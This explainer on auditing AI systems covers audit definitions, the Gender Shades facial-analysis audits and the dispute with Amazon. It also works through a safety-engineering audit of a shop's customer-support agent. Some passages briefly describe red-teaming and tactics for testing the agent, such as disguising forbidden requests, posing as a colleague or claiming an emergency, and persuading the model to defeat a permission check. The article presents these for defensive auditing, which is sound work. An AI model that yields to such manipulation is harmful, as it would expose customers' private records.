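# Auditing AI Systems for Compliance with Safety Constraints

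## What an AI audit is and what it checks against

An AI audit is a check of an AI system, or of the company that builds or runs it, against stated requirements, ending in a reported conclusion that other people can rely on. The requirements may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own policy, and the system may be anything from software that sorts job applications to a general-purpose chatbot. According to *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, regulators can use audits to find out whether a system meets legal standards, developers to catch risks in their own products, and outsiders to decide how to deal with a company. A law New York City enacted in 2021 lets employers use AI in hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year.

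People use the word "audit" loosely, however. Researchers complained in 2021 that it had grown ambiguous as audits multiplied, and Mökander adds that without a shared meaning, nobody can easily verify a company's claim to have passed one.

### The parts of an audit

The most exact definitions of an audit come from older fields, such as auditing how organisations run themselves. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far the subject fulfils the audit criteria, which are a set of requirements. Evidence means records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then considers all the findings together to reach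 a conclusion.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for people who check company accounts and other corporate reports, also counts the report's readers as a party. IAASB (2021) requires at least three parties: the practitioner who does the checking, the party responsible for what is being checked, and the intended users of the report. The responsible party can be one of those users but not the only one. Users can belong to the same organisation as the responsible party, as when a supervisory board wants assurance about information from the executives below it.

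Suppose a city wants to know whether a résumé-screening program discriminates by sex. The subject of the audit is the program as one employer has set it up. The auditor needs a criterion to judge the results, and might use the four-fifths rule from US employment regulation, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect when it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. The employer's logs supply the evidence. If the program passed 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. The auditor concludes that the program fails the criterion and reports this to the city, which can act on it.

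Fairness is easier to audit than safety. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that regulations already specify some notions of fairness, while much work on AI safety relies on the view that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". That view gives an auditor nothing to check against, so somebody must first write down what the system may not do.

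Writers on AI also disagree about how independent an auditor must be from the developer. *AI auditing* (2024) allows a team of the developer's own employees to do the audit if the team is separate from the engineers who built the system and the team's work informs a consequential judgement about the technology. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) requires an independent outside auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an evaluation of the whole system and its risks.

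### Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

Much of what companies publish about the safety of their models consists of evaluations, which measure what a model or system does, for instance by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions (a benchmark). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit can use evidence from both, but an evaluation alone does not establish compliance.

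According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), every audit involves developing a method and rules, collecting evidence by that method, and judging the evidence in a report. Evaluation is part of the second stage. Different bodies can take on different stages, so a government institute might design a test that a private laboratory runs and an auditor interprets. Accountants make a similar distinction. Under the IAASB framework, a practitioner who carries out agreed procedures and reports only the facts has not given assurance, and should avoid using the word "audit" in a way that might confuse readers.

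Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers try to make a system break its rules, for example by disguising a forbidden request or spreading it over many messages. A successful attempt proves that the failure can happen, but a failed one is harder to interpret because it depends on the testers' skill and time. *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for documenting evaluations, lists red-teaming and benchmarks as methods. It also covers whether the evaluators had enough time and which later changes would make their results obsolete.

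Continuous monitoring means watching a system while people use it. Brundage and colleagues want it because AI products change constantly, as do the software around them and the way people use them, so a sound audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Vadlamani and colleagues go further and treat auditing itself as monitoring, in which the auditor estimates the risk that the system violates a constraint and updates that estimate as the system runs. This is a useful way to handle uncertain evidence, but it becomes an audit only when somebody decides what risk of violation is acceptable and reports the result to a person who depends on it.

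### Hazards, safety constraints and safeguards

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a microwave oven that produces microwaves with its door open is hazardous even in an empty kitchen, because it could hurt someone who stood close enough for long enough.

A safety constraint is a stated limit on what the system may do, set to prevent the hazard. For example, eCFR's *Microwave ovens*, part of the online edition of the US federal regulations, limits the radiation that may leak from an oven. At any point 5 centimetres or more from the surface, the leakage may not exceed 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before sale, or 5 milliwatts afterwards. The Food and Drug Administration's guide *Microwave Ovens* describes the 5-milliwatt limit as far below the level known to harm people, so an oven can violate the constraint without injuring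 anyone.

Safeguards are technical or human measures that keep the constraint satisfied. Each microwave oven must have at least two interlocks, which stop the microwaves when the door opens. If an interlock fails, a monitor must disable the oven until someone repairs it. The human safeguards include warning labels and service instructions for technicians to test the interlocks before powering up the oven and to measure leakage before returning it.

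An inspector can check the constraint or the safeguards, and the two checks reveal different things. The rule requires leakage to be measured with the oven running at maximum output and about 275 millilitres of water inside. The highest reading must stay within the limit after allowing for instrument error. The rule also requires that no single component failure disable all the interlocks, which a leakage reading cannot establish. In one oven described in an FDA notice, a bare connector came loose, touched the next terminal and became welded to it. This bypassed every interlock, so the oven would run with its door open. The manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the regulator judged the case an isolated one. A leakage test done before the connector came loose would presumably have missed the weakness in the wiring.

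The same terms apply to a chatbot. A hazard would be the chatbot giving a user workable instructions for making a weapon, a safety constraint would be a rule that it must never produce such instructions, and the safeguards might include training it to refuse, filtering its answers and having staff review suspicious accounts. The hard part is measuring compliance, because there is no equivalent of a leakage meter for conversations.

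### Functional and compliance audits

Vadlamani and colleagues sort audits of deployed AI into six types by target, two of which recur throughout the debate. A functional audit judges from a system's behaviour whether it works as intended in use. The auditor looks for performance that declines as real inputs drift away from the test data, and for uses that nobody planned. A compliance audit asks whether a system or company meets a law, a standard or its own published policy. (The other types concern infrastructure, the way people interact with the system, safety and security, and effects on society at large.)

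Two cases in Mökander's review show why functional and compliance audits cannot replace each other. A woman with a competitive CV could not find work because a vetting program had confused her with somebody of the same name and postcode who had an alleged criminal offence on file. A functional audit looks for errors like this. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, drew public anger in 2020 after investigators revealed that it had collected billions of images from social media without people's consent. People would have objected to this however accurately the product matched faces. Whether a compliance audit would have caught the problem depends on the audit's criteria. Mökander considers it unclear whether the company broke the law, so an auditor checking only against the law might have passed it, while one checking against a policy on consent would not have.

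### Who audits, and what they can see

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. An organisation conducts a first-party audit on itself, or has someone do it on its behalf. A customer or another party with an interest in the organisation conducts a second-party audit, as when a bank examines a model it intends to buy. An independent organisation, such as a certification body or a regulator, conducts a third-party audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the company did not hire and calls hired outsiders "external". Under ISO's broader definition, a firm can be a third party even if the developer pays it, so readers cannot tell from the label alone who paid for the audit.

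What an auditor can access matters as much as who the auditor is. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Brundage and colleagues define two deeper levels. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model, such as its written reasoning or a sample of internal logs. "White-box" access covers everything about the model, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Inside access extends beyond the model to all kinds of non-public information, including board minutes, incident reports and interviews with staff. It can also include a version of the model with most of its safety training removed, which lets the auditor measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

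According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, regulators have either of these, and academic researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have black-box access. The people with the most access are therefore mostly the least independent. Mökander describes a similar split between narrow and broad audits. Narrow audits test a system's outputs and don't need its maker's permission. Broad audits examine how the company develops and manages its systems, which can show where a fault came from but requires the company to grant access.

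### Three older practices

Financial audit supplied the model of a professional outsider who reports to people with money at stake. Its modern history began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Accountancy bodies soon formed to certify independent auditors. At first, auditors compared past transactions with a fixed baseline. Since the 1980s, they have also examined companies' processes for risks that have not yet caused a loss. In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the sociologist Michael Power called the result a "ritual of verification" and argued that an auditor's main product is comfort. Mökander reads this fairly generously, because a regular and open procedure can build trust between parties whose interests conflict. But a poor audit can also comfort its readers, who may have no way to tell that it is poor.

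Safety audits began in industrial Britain, where workplaces were dangerous and unions pressed employers for better conditions. Auditors use checklists, interviews and other tools to compare a business's practices with its own policies and the law. Mökander groups operational safety audits in aviation with these. According to the engineering research behind the practice, most accidents in engineered systems result from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling rather than broken parts, so safety auditors study the organisation as well as the equipment. Safety audits can become box-ticking, which gives a false sense of security, and auditors often struggle to obtain evidence because they need the company's cooperation.

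Tests for discrimination don't need cooperation from those being tested. In the simplest version, researchers send two applicants who are alike except for one trait, such as race, to the same employers or landlords. If one group does better across many trials, the trait is the likely cause. Social scientists have run these "audit studies" since the 1950s to detect conduct that few people would admit to. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under white-sounding or black-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Many of these researchers wanted to expose injustice and provoke a reaction rather than offer reassurance. Audits of commercial facial-analysis products in 2018 and 2019 brought their approach to AI.

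### Four views of what AI audits are for

Some auditors favour having outsiders test products in the form the public uses, because such tests need no permission and other people can repeat them. Others, drawing more on safety engineering, prefer to start from the hazards and check whether each safety constraint holds and whether its safeguards work. Still others, including Brundage and colleagues, want to audit the whole company with inside access and grade each audit by the level of assurance it provides. Sceptics argue that a weak or narrow audit can leave the public worse off by letting a company claim more safety or fairness than anyone has shown, a practice known as audit-washing.

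Researchers disagree about how well behavioural tests can show whether a system meets a constraint, and whether that evidence is still reliable when a company or a model expects the audit. They also disagree about whether an auditor can be independent when the company chooses and pays it, and whether legally required audits achieve much.

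## The case for testing products from outside

An outsider can test an AI product by becoming a customer. The maker doesn't choose the test questions and can't veto the results, and the test covers the product that people buy. The auditor can also name the companies, which lets customers compare products and gives each company a reason to worry about how it compares with its rivals. An auditor who needs a company's consent for inside access may have to negotiate any of these conditions.

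Outside tests can also find faults that companies had little reason to look for. In written testimony to a US House committee, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini (2019) described what people in the industry told her after she audited facial-analysis products. One company's head of quality assurance regretted not testing accuracy on darker-skinned faces. The company had thought it could sell the product without that extra work. At other companies, junior staff had noticed signs of trouble, but senior managers had not prioritized them.

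Buolamwini's two audits, published in 2018 and 2019, are the usual evidence that this approach works. Both tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini came to the subject by accident. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, she was a graduate student working on an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads, and its commercial face-tracking software did not work reliably for darker-skinned users. She then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some failed to detect a face, and the others consistently got her gender wrong.

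In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) turned this experience into a systematic test. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing set of test photographs and 86.2% of another. A program could score well on either set while often failing on darker faces. So they built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Politicians were convenient because their identities are public and governments post their photographs under permissive licences. The six countries had many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. In the finished set, 44.6% of the people were women and 46.4% had darker skin.

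The researchers labelled skin type instead of race, because one racial category can cover many skin colours and its meaning varies between countries. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to assess how skin reacts to the sun, and counted the first three of its six types as lighter and the last three as darker. Three people labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The labellers judged gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. They used only "male" and "female" because the products gave only those two answers, so the audit could not show how the products treated people who fit neither label.

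In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Microsoft and IBM were large sellers of such services. The researchers added Face++ because earlier work suggested that face-recognition systems did best on people from the region that produced them. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on existing gender tests. The table shows the error rates.

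| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the overall figures would not have known about the problem. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the set but accounted for at least 61% of each service's errors. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have obscured the problem, since Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. For women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the services were wrong nearly 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

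Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits had consistent lighting and poses and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained, and every error Microsoft's service made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The researchers suspected that the training data lacked certain face shapes or styles of dress and hair, but they could not check because the companies had not described that data.

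The audit also had no official criterion to apply. Buolamwini pointed out in her *Written Testimony* of May 2019, given to a different House committee, that no standard defined how large a difference between groups was too large. Gender Shades was thus a functional audit against the auditors' own criterion, that a product should work about equally well for everyone likely to encounter it. The error rates were 0.3% for one group and 34.7% for another, and few readers would have needed a precise threshold to judge that difference too large.

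### Warning the companies before publication

Buolamwini and Gebru gave all three companies advance notice by sending them a copy of the paper, with the company names removed, on 19 December 2017. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018. When Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference later that month, she also showed IBM's figures for an updated version of its service.

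This procedure closely resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security. A researcher reports a security flaw privately, gives the maker time to fix it and protect users, and then publishes the finding. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, later published a report on applying the lessons of security disclosure to harm from algorithms, including "bug bounties", or payments to outsiders who report faults.

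The arrangement depends on goodwill, even in security, where it is much better established. Lawfare describes how security researchers reacted angrily after Microsoft used the language of criminal enforcement about disclosure. Microsoft then said it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research. AI auditors have similar worries. Testing a product in ways its maker doesn't advertise may breach the terms of service or, in the United States, the law against computer misuse. Buolamwini and Gebru reduced this risk by testing services sold to software developers and using them much as a developer would. An outside audit may not need the company's permission in practice, but the auditor's legal position can still be uncertain.

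### The second round of tests

For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits again on 21 August 2018 to see what had changed. They tested the three original services and added two, Amazon's Rekognition and a service from a small company called Kairos. By then the three companies named in Gender Shades had all released new versions, IBM after 66 days and Microsoft and Face++ after about six months.

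All three companies named in Gender Shades had improved most on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate for them fell from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to about 4%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. Overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies had not sacrificed general accuracy for fairness. Darker-skinned women were still the group with the highest error rate at each company. The two companies that Gender Shades had not named did far worse. Amazon's service misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

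IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, about a fifth of what the auditors found. *Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) traced the difference to which answers IBM counted. The service attaches a confidence score to each answer, and IBM counted only answers with a score above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. Either method can be defensible, depending on how customers use the product, but a company that tests itself can choose the one that makes its product look better.

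### Whether publicity caused the improvement

The timing of the improvements suggests that the audit had an effect, as does their pattern, since the biggest gains came where the audit had found the biggest problem. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Amazon and Kairos had not been under the same pressure, and their poor results also seem to be evidence that the audit made a difference.

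That comparison is weaker than it looks because it involves only five companies, and nobody assigned them at random to be named or left alone. The researchers chose Amazon because the police were using its product, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades, so the audit had some effect on Kairos too. More seriously, nobody had run the test on either company's service in 2017. Their error rates in 2018 resembled those of the other three companies a year earlier, but the two services might have been improving quickly or not at all. The second audit shows that they were behind in August 2018, but not that they had improved less.

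The companies had other reasons to act. IBM's Ruchir Puri told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months, so it started well before the auditors sent their paper. He said the model wasn't "specifically a response" to the audit, although IBM had used Buolamwini's test to address her questions. IBM later credited her with more influence. In Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), the company described a "very fruitful relationship" that had informed its new database of a million face images. Companies also update products without public shaming. Amazon says it made significant improvements to Rekognition in November 2018, two months before the second audit named it.

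Even if the audit caused the improvement, it can't show which part mattered. The same three companies received a private warning and then bad publicity, and either alone might have been enough.

It is also unclear whether the improvement extended to ordinary snapshots. The auditors had not given the companies the portraits between the two rounds, but the 2018 paper explained how to assemble a similar set, so a company could have tuned its product only to well-lit official portraits. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that well-intentioned audits of face systems can harm the people they are supposed to protect, and such a narrow fix would be one way to cause that harm.

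The audit probably hastened the changes at IBM and Microsoft and directed them towards the people who most needed them. It is unknown how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The second round showed that companies could greatly reduce the error rates within months once they decided to.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the second audit the day after it appeared. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

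Wood's first complaint was that the auditors had tested the wrong function. Facial analysis describes a face, such as by guessing gender or spotting glasses, while facial recognition matches a face to a particular person. Police use recognition, which in Rekognition ran on different technology and training data from analysis. This is a fair point about what the error rates mean, because a service that mistakes a woman for a man will not necessarily mistake her for somebody else. According to DevClass, an open letter defending the audit replied that Raji and Buolamwini wanted to show the need for rigorous testing across combinations of sex and skin type, and had not claimed to measure the accuracy of recognition.

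Later evidence supported the concern more strongly than the audit could. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs show the same person. Many produced false matches between 10 and 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The problem therefore did occur in face recognition, though these results do not prove that it occurred in Rekognition.

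Wood also objected that the auditors had not stated a confidence threshold. Amazon recommended that police accept only matches with a confidence of at least 99%, and it found no false matches when it compared parliamentary portraits with a database of a million faces at that setting. Wood did not report how many true matches the service missed, and a stricter threshold generally increases that number. Customers also did not have to follow Amazon's recommendation. One of them, the Washington County Sheriff's Office, said it neither set nor used a threshold, according to Biometric Update. An audit at the recommended setting would therefore not have tested the service as that office used it.

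The third dispute was about which version of Rekognition the auditors had tested. They ran their tests in August, Amazon updated the product in November, and the paper came out in January. Wood said that Amazon had since tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in accuracy. Amazon may well have fixed the problem by then. But its post gave no error rates, and sorting people by ethnicity can hide differences in skin type within a group, which is why Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided doing so. Delay is a weakness of outside audits, because researchers may need months to publish and the company can change its product in the meantime, leaving the results out of date when they appear.

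Amazon added that it could not reproduce the results. Buolamwini replied in her June testimony that her method had been public since 2017 and that anyone could use the photographs for non-commercial purposes. Researchers at IBM and Microsoft who could not accept those terms had built their own comparable sets. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* lists Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, among the first 26 people to sign the open letter. More than 70 people eventually signed it.

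### The moratoria and testing since then

The letter asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, and in June 2020 Amazon did so for at least a year. IBM left the facial-recognition market altogether. Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress regulated the technology. All three acted during nationwide protests over racial injustice, which were probably the immediate cause. The audits had also contributed, since shareholders, civil-rights groups and members of Congress had been citing them in letters for two years. The error rates alone could not justify moratoria this broad. In May 2019, Buolamwini had argued for a moratorium on police use partly because even an accurate system can be used for mass surveillance, an objection that no accuracy test can resolve.

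The error rates are now outdated, since they describe services from 2017 and 2018, at least one of which no longer exists. By 2025, government laboratories were doing much of the regular independent testing of face systems. NIST runs ongoing tests of both face recognition and face analysis, including software that estimates age. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the face-search tool attached to the national police database. Results published in 2025 showed that at some settings the tool returned false matches more often for black and Asian people than for white people.

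Government laboratories can use many more photographs than two academics could collect, but NIST depends on developers to submit their software. In 2019 Wood said that NIST could not download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's cloud, though he welcomed working with the agency on another method. A researcher with a customer account could have tested Rekognition without downloading it.

### Why this audit was feasible

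Gender classification was unusually easy to audit from outside. Each service had one narrow task with two possible answers, and the companies sold access through a public interface. The auditors had the expected answer for every portrait before they began, and few people would have disputed most of those answers. The set contained only about 270 darker-skinned women, but that was enough to expose the problem because the error rates were above 20%.

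For many safety constraints, the public interface is the only one of these advantages an auditor has. One example is the rule that a chatbot must never give workable instructions for making a weapon. No fixed list of questions covers the task, because users can phrase a forbidden request in countless ways. There is no answer key either, because judging whether instructions would work takes an expert, who may have no safe or legal way to try them. If the chatbot broke the rule once in every 10,000 attempts, a test with 270 questions would almost certainly find no violation.

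The interface also reveals little about the safeguards. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The outsider also can't see whether anyone at the company would have noticed a user who kept trying.

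## The case for auditing safety constraints and their safeguards

Safety engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the hazards, the constraints and the safeguards. An auditor who follows this method tests how a product behaves and also examines staff procedures and records that customers can't see.

Much of the method comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on the safety of software-controlled systems. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system in use, including the software's operators, the organisation around them and the conditions they work under. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) applies her lessons to AI and objects that AI safety research has concentrated on the model and paid too little attention to how people use it.

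### Why a product that works can be unsafe

Reliable software does what its specification requires, but the specification can be wrong or incomplete. In a 2012 book, Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

Dobbe gives the example of a Tesla Model S that hit a truck crossing a Florida highway in May 2016 while Autopilot was on. The Tesla's driver died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and it could not do so. The design also let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, against the company's own guidance. Testing Autopilot against its specification could not have revealed either problem, because the specification did not require the system to identify crossing trucks or keep drivers attentive.

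*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that its software met the safety requirements, and that software-related accidents came from flaws in the requirements themselves. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, nobody had properly addressed the danger of a fault in a single sensor. This record partly reflects the aviation industry's skill at verification, which is slow and expensive. AI developers have no comparable way to verify what a model has learned, so they should expect verification failures as well as flawed requirements.

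A functional audit judges whether a system works as intended, so it misses any harm that the specification overlooks. Gender Shades avoided this problem because the fault its auditors were looking for was the wrong answer itself. In other cases, the output can be acceptable and the result still harmful. Dobbe describes software that predicts where crime will happen. Its developers can correct its outputs for bias, but officers who use their discretion in a biased way will still make more arrests in already over-policed neighbourhoods. Those arrests may then become training data for the next version.

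### A support agent with access to customer records

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. The agent can issue refunds and read customer records, which contain names, addresses and past orders. The shop's specification asks for quick and correct answers. One customer has moved to get away from a former partner. He finds an order number on a discarded parcel, types it in with her name, and asks where her next order is going. The agent gives him the correct address within seconds.

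The agent did what the shop specified, and the conversation would pass a test of speed and accuracy. A safety auditor would start from the loss, which is that a dangerous person learns where a customer lives. The hazard is that the agent can disclose a record to someone whose identity nobody has checked.

Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the system must not disclose anything from a customer's record until it has verified that the person asking is that customer. The constraint applies to the whole system, not just the model, so it also covers automatic emails and any employee who takes over the conversation. The shop must also define "verified". It can't stop customers from throwing away parcel labels, but it can decide to accept a code sent to the customer's phone as proof of identity and to reject an order number. Dobbe recommends drawing a system's boundary this way, so that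 it includes the conditions its designers can partly control.

Leveson distinguishes four ways in which control can fail, and each suggests a gap to look for. A controller can take an unsafe action, as when the agent accepts the order number as proof. It can omit a necessary action, perhaps because the shop added the identity check to its chat window and forgot about email. It can act at the wrong time, as when the agent confirms the address before asking for the code. Or it can continue an action too long or stop it too soon, for example if the agent still treats a conversation as verified after someone else has sat down at a shared computer.

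The same reasoning produces other constraints for refunds, such as a rule that money may return only to the card that paid.

### Checking each safeguard

In the model that Dobbe takes from Leveson, anyone who controls a process needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and an accurate idea of how it behaves. He argues that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what happens when these are missing. The authorities used a risk-scoring system to look for fraud and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families, many of whom fell deep into debt. The system used illegitimate inputs, did not account for the effects of a false accusation on a family, and had no constraint to prevent false accusations.

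An auditor of the shop would ask whether anyone has written the constraint down, whether anything can block a disclosure, whether staff can see what the agent disclosed, and whether they understand how the agent behaves. In this example, the shop relies on four safeguards: a permission check, an instruction to the model, human review and logs.

**The permission check** is ordinary software between the model and the customer database that releases a record only after verification. The auditor would inspect its code and settings, above all to find out what marks a customer as verified. If the model can set that mark, anyone who persuades the model to release a record has also defeated the check. To test the check, the auditor would request a dummy customer's record through every channel, using no code, an expired code and another customer's code. The auditor would also ask for a list of every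 program and employee able to read the database, because an old reporting tool, for example, might bypass the check.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of component a guard. It enforces a limit while the system runs, and engineers can rely on it without fully understanding the more complicated component behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby compare it to the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which depends on a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, rather than a detailed picture of the core.

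The instruction forbids the model from disclosing a record before verification. An auditor would read it alongside the model's other instructions, since another instruction to settle every request in one message might conflict with it. The auditor would test it by posing as a colleague, claiming an emergency or asking only for the postcode. The auditor would also ask for the shop's own test results and check that they apply to the current version of the model.

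An instruction is weak protection by itself. If 1,000 people a day ask about an order before verifying their identity, a model that follows the instruction 99.9% of the time will disclose about one record a day. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the company and government safety frameworks they examined rely on methods like red-teaming and then correct problems by adjusting the model. They compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse.

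**Human review** covers customers who have lost their phones and refunds above a certain amount. The auditor would look at what reviewers see on their screens, because someone who sees only the agent's recommendation has little reason to disagree with it. The auditor would also mix dummy cases with false proof of identity into the real ones to see whether reviewers catch them, and would check workload figures, because reviewers who approve nearly everything within ten seconds aren't really reviewing the shop's cases.

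When reviewers miss something, the fault may not be theirs alone. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators identified her inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Leveson recommends giving operators enough time to act and making errors visible while they are still reversible. By that standard, human review is better suited to refunds, which the shop can hold for a day, than to addresses, which can't be taken back once a stranger has read them.

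**The logs** should show which record the agent opened, when, for whom and after what verification, as well as the requests that the permission check blocked. An auditor would pick a few conversations and try to reconstruct them from start to finish, which may be difficult if the chat provider, the shop's database and the payment company all keep separate logs. The auditor would also check who can edit or delete entries, and whether the agent can.

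Logs can create a new hazard because they may contain the same addresses that the permission check protects. Engineers of critical systems expect safeguards to introduce new hazards. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the designers of an aircraft with a fire-suppression system in its electronics bay must consider what happens if that system fails. The shop should likewise look for hazards again after adding a safeguard.

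### Whether anyone notices a violation

A log doesn't stop a disclosure or repair the damage. An auditor could test whether the shop detects violations by arranging one with a dummy customer, then seeing how long it takes somebody to notice and what they do next. The auditor would also ask for the shop's record of real violations and check, for several of them, whether the shop warned the customer, found the cause, fixed it and tested the fix. An empty record may mean that the safeguards work or that nobody is looking, and the arranged violation helps to tell which.

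These checks need repeating because safeguards tend to weaken. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems drift towards higher risk in predictable ways, especially under pressure to cut costs. A shop might relax its identity check during the Christmas rush and never tighten it again. An audit should therefore check whether staff and software enforce the constraint in daily operation, and whether the reasoning behind the design still holds.

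Dobbe also wants audits to cover every level of the organisation, include the people the system affects, and avoid punishment, since staff who fear blame will hide problems. Avoiding punishment is hard to reconcile with a compliance audit, because a regulator who can impose fines may read it. An organisation that expects a fine for every violation it records has a reason to record fewer.

### Monitoring and records between audits

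An auditor visits only occasionally, so much of the evidence has to come from the company's own monitoring. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides that monitoring into six categories, drawing on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The table applies these categories to the support agent.

| Category | What it measures | Example for the support agent |
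|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Are answers about orders still correct after a model update? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Do the permission check and logs keep running? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Can reviewers see why the agent recommended a refund? |
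| Security | Where the system is vulnerable to attack and misuse | Can an impostor obtain a record? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards, controls and guidelines | Did every disclosure come after verification? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects, including on human flourishing | Do many shops using the same agent expose customers in the same way? |

Evidence about a safety constraint comes from several of these categories, although none of them is called safety. Vadlamani and colleagues based their six types of audit on the categories and put safety together with security. Compliance monitoring provides the most direct evidence, because it can compare each disclosure with the rule. Security monitoring covers deliberate attempts to break the rule, operational monitoring covers failures of the permission check and logs, and human-factors monitoring covers the reviewers.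 Functionality monitoring matters mainly when an update changes how the model follows its instruction, and large-scale impacts matter least to a single shop.

The workshops and papers covered operational and compliance monitoring less than the other categories, although both are important for checking a constraint. Rao and colleagues also report practical problems at each stage. Companies struggle to combine logs from different systems, and human reviewers may not keep up as use grows. Participants said it was unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. An outside auditor could answer that question for one company by checking a sample of its monitoring results against the underlying records.

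An earlier proposal, *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021), describes what those records should contain. It recommends that independent auditors examine a risk assessment made before the system goes into use, an audit trail of its operation, and the system's compliance with the rules of the places and industries where it operates. The group behind the proposal included researchers, NASA engineers and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

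The shop's risk assessment would describe the hazard and the reasoning that led to the constraint. Falco and colleagues want developers to consider everyone the system might affect, because developers can miss dangers that are obvious to other people. A shop that consulted a domestic-violence charity would probably have thought of the former partner. Falco and colleagues also suggest mathematical proofs for features that engineers understand well, such as the permission check, and stress tests where nobody can define all the states a system might enter, as with the model.

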